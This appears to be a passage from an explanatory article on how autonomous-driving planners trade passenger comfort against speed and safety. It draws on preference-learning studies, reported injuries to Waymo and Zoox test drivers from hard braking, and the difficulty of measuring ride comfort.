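None of these methods determines how much comfort passengers would trade for a faster trip. Some researchers leave the choice to the user. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a single planner that accepts different weights for its objectives while driving. The planner's average jerk fell as the weight on comfort rose, but passengers would still have to guess how a given weight, such as 0.6, would feel.

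People find it easier to compare rides. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) starts with a rough model of preferences based on recorded human driving, then uses such comparisons to refine the planner's weights. The researchers tested the method on a simulated passenger whose preferences they had written themselves, so they could check how closely it matched those preferences, but not whether real people would answer consistently.

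*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which also uses simulated passengers, illustrates a more basic difficulty: different weights can explain similar choices. For Alice, a simulated passenger who cares only about speed, the method correctly gave speed between 87% and 98% of the total weight. For another, Bob, the learned weights did not reproduce the formula behind his preferences. Harder acceleration makes passengers sicker, so a large weight on acceleration and a small one on sickness can explain much the same choices as the reverse.

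A planner that is wrong about what a passenger dislikes may choose badly in a new situation. If a passenger dislikes getting sick but the planner has learned that he dislikes strong acceleration, it may drive him comfortably across town and then make him sick in a traffic queue, where slow surging can cause sickness without strong acceleration.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study in which 43 regular users of driver assistance repeatedly drove a route with a system that controlled their speed. They could override it with the pedals or change the set speed, and after each drive the system adjusted its speeds at the places where they had intervened.

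Because people react late and tend to overcorrect, the system shifts the start of each pedal intervention up to 3 s earlier, then averages the driver's speed with its own. If the system slows to 50 km/h for a bend and the driver speeds up to 60 km/h, it will try about 55 km/h next time. If the driver again speeds up to 60 km/h, it will then try 57.5 km/h. Participants were significantly more satisfied with the adaptive system than with the original one, and intervened significantly less often.

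The result shows that a car can learn from feedback without prompting people for it, but the participants were drivers, and a robotaxi passenger has no pedals with which to intervene. The method also assumes that people who do not intervene are content, but a passenger may be uncomfortable and say nothing.

Interventions can be misleading too. In an earlier road test, one driver pressed the accelerator four times as the car slowed for two lower speed limits. The driver explained that they wanted the car to slow down later and more smoothly, but a planner might infer that they wanted to go faster. Schwager and colleagues also cite evidence that people intervene at particular bends and not at similar ones elsewhere. A single set of weights cannot reproduce this pattern, so their system learns a speed for each place.

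### Test drivers hurt by hard braking

Companies that run robotaxis have to make these trade-offs on public roads. In August 2026, TechCrunch used data from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration to report on injuries to people riding in Waymo and Zoox vehicles during testing. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. A Chinese summary of the same reporting, 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), lists 16 at Waymo's contractor and up to eight at Zoox.

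Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, adds that the contractor, Transdev, reported 11 of the injuries for 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. Richman describes an injury with a different cause, in which a fast-turning steering wheel caught a driver's hand when the car unexpectedly reversed.

In one of the worst cases, a Waymo vehicle braked hard after detecting children in its path, and the test driver missed 175 days of work. In another, a Waymo vehicle braked in Phoenix for no known reason, and the driver could not work for more than 150 days. Zoox drivers also described sudden stops for debris that did not exist and stops caused by the automated system shutting down. Some told TechCrunch that hard braking was still injuring people in July 2026.

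Waymo replied that safety was its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it had driven with human operators. Zoox said that it took injuries seriously, that hard braking was sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles driven. Both replies are reasonable, but an injury rate is a poor measure of comfort. For every stop that injures someone, many others may only frighten people or spill their coffee, and these would not appear in workplace injury records.

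The injuries also do not show how often ordinary riders experience such stops, because test drivers spend whole shifts in the vehicles, often with software not ready for the public. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* (2026) notes that the test vehicles were not necessarily the models that carry passengers, and included modified Toyota Highlanders.

### Necessary and needless braking

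The cases involving children and imaginary debris are connected, because a car has to decide whether to brake before it can be certain what is ahead. Suppose a developer considers a crash 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop. If p is the probability that the hazard is real and that only hard braking will avoid it, the car should brake hard when

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 1

Braking hard is the correct decision whenever the probability p that the stop is needed is above about 0.1%. At that probability, about 999 of every 1,000 hard stops would turn out to be needless, even though each was correct given the information the car had. An emergency exception to a comfort limit has the same problem, because the car must first detect the emergency.

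Developers can reduce the conflict by improving the sensors, or by programming the car to slow gently while it collects more data and brake hard only if the hazard proves real. Fewer needless stops would improve safety as well as comfort. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the US road safety regulator had opened an investigation into Zoox after motorcycles rear-ended two vehicles that had braked suddenly. According to 凤凰网, Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct their braking, and the regulator later closed the case.

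A count of hard stops does not show why a car braked. Suppose three cars each brake hard ten times in a month. The first usually brakes for objects that are not there, so it needs better perception. The second follows other cars too closely and has to brake hard whenever they do, so it needs a longer headway. The third brakes hard only for people who run out from behind parked vans. A fourth car could have a lower count because it fails to brake for real hazards. To tell these cars apart, an investigator would need the sensor recordings and an estimate of what would have happened without the braking.

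Operators publish little data that would help weigh comfort against safety and progress. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, reports that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes, but such accounts do not show how common these events are. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) describes Waymo as the only major operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. Without mileage, researchers could not calculate a rate of hard stops, even from a complete list. Companies also do not publicly report figures on sleeping customers or emergencies during rides, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*.

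Crash statistics are not designed to capture ride quality. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared robotaxis with human drivers using only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the researchers classed a crash as unlikely to be reported if someone complained of pain but left the scene. This makes sense for comparing crash rates, but a painful stop without a collision would not enter the data. No public survey appears to ask a representative sample of robotaxi riders how comfortable they find the braking.

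### Why comfort has no common unit

Even complete records would not settle how to combine different kinds of discomfort into one number. A hard stop lasts a few seconds and is measured by its peak deceleration in m/s². Motion sickness builds up over many minutes, and its dose is measured in m/s^1.5. Perceived risk may be rated from 0 to 10. To add these together, someone has to decide, for example, how many minutes of mild nausea are as bad as one hard stop.

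The period over which a planner compares paths also matters. If it compares them over four seconds, a slight surge adds almost nothing to the motion sickness dose, so the planner barely penalizes it, however often the vehicle has surged before. The planner can account for the build-up only if it tracks motion from the start of the trip.

Averages create the opposite problem. Suppose a passenger would rate a 20-minute ride 8 out of 10 throughout, except for a five-second emergency stop rated 1. The average is 7.97, which is higher than for a ride rated a steady 7.9. Most people would probably prefer the steady ride. Scoring each ride by its worst moment would rank the steady ride higher, but it would also give the ride with one bad stop the same score as a ride rated 1 throughout.

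For this reason, designers sometimes judge different aims differently. In *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Naidja, Font and colleagues (2025) judge safety by the most dangerous moment of a manoeuvre and efficiency by the total travel time, then combine both with measures of jerk in a single objective. They state that safety has the highest priority, but a combined objective guarantees this only if no reduction in travel time or jerk can outweigh a loss of safety.

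Travel time could be used to compare comfort with progress. Researchers could let passengers experience a ride with a hard stop and a slower ride without one, then ask how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid the stop. The answers would vary, and a passenger who is late for a train might accept none, but developers could still use them to estimate how much time passengers would trade for comfort. The answers could not determine how much weight to give safety, because pedestrians and other drivers share the risk and have no say in the passenger's choice.
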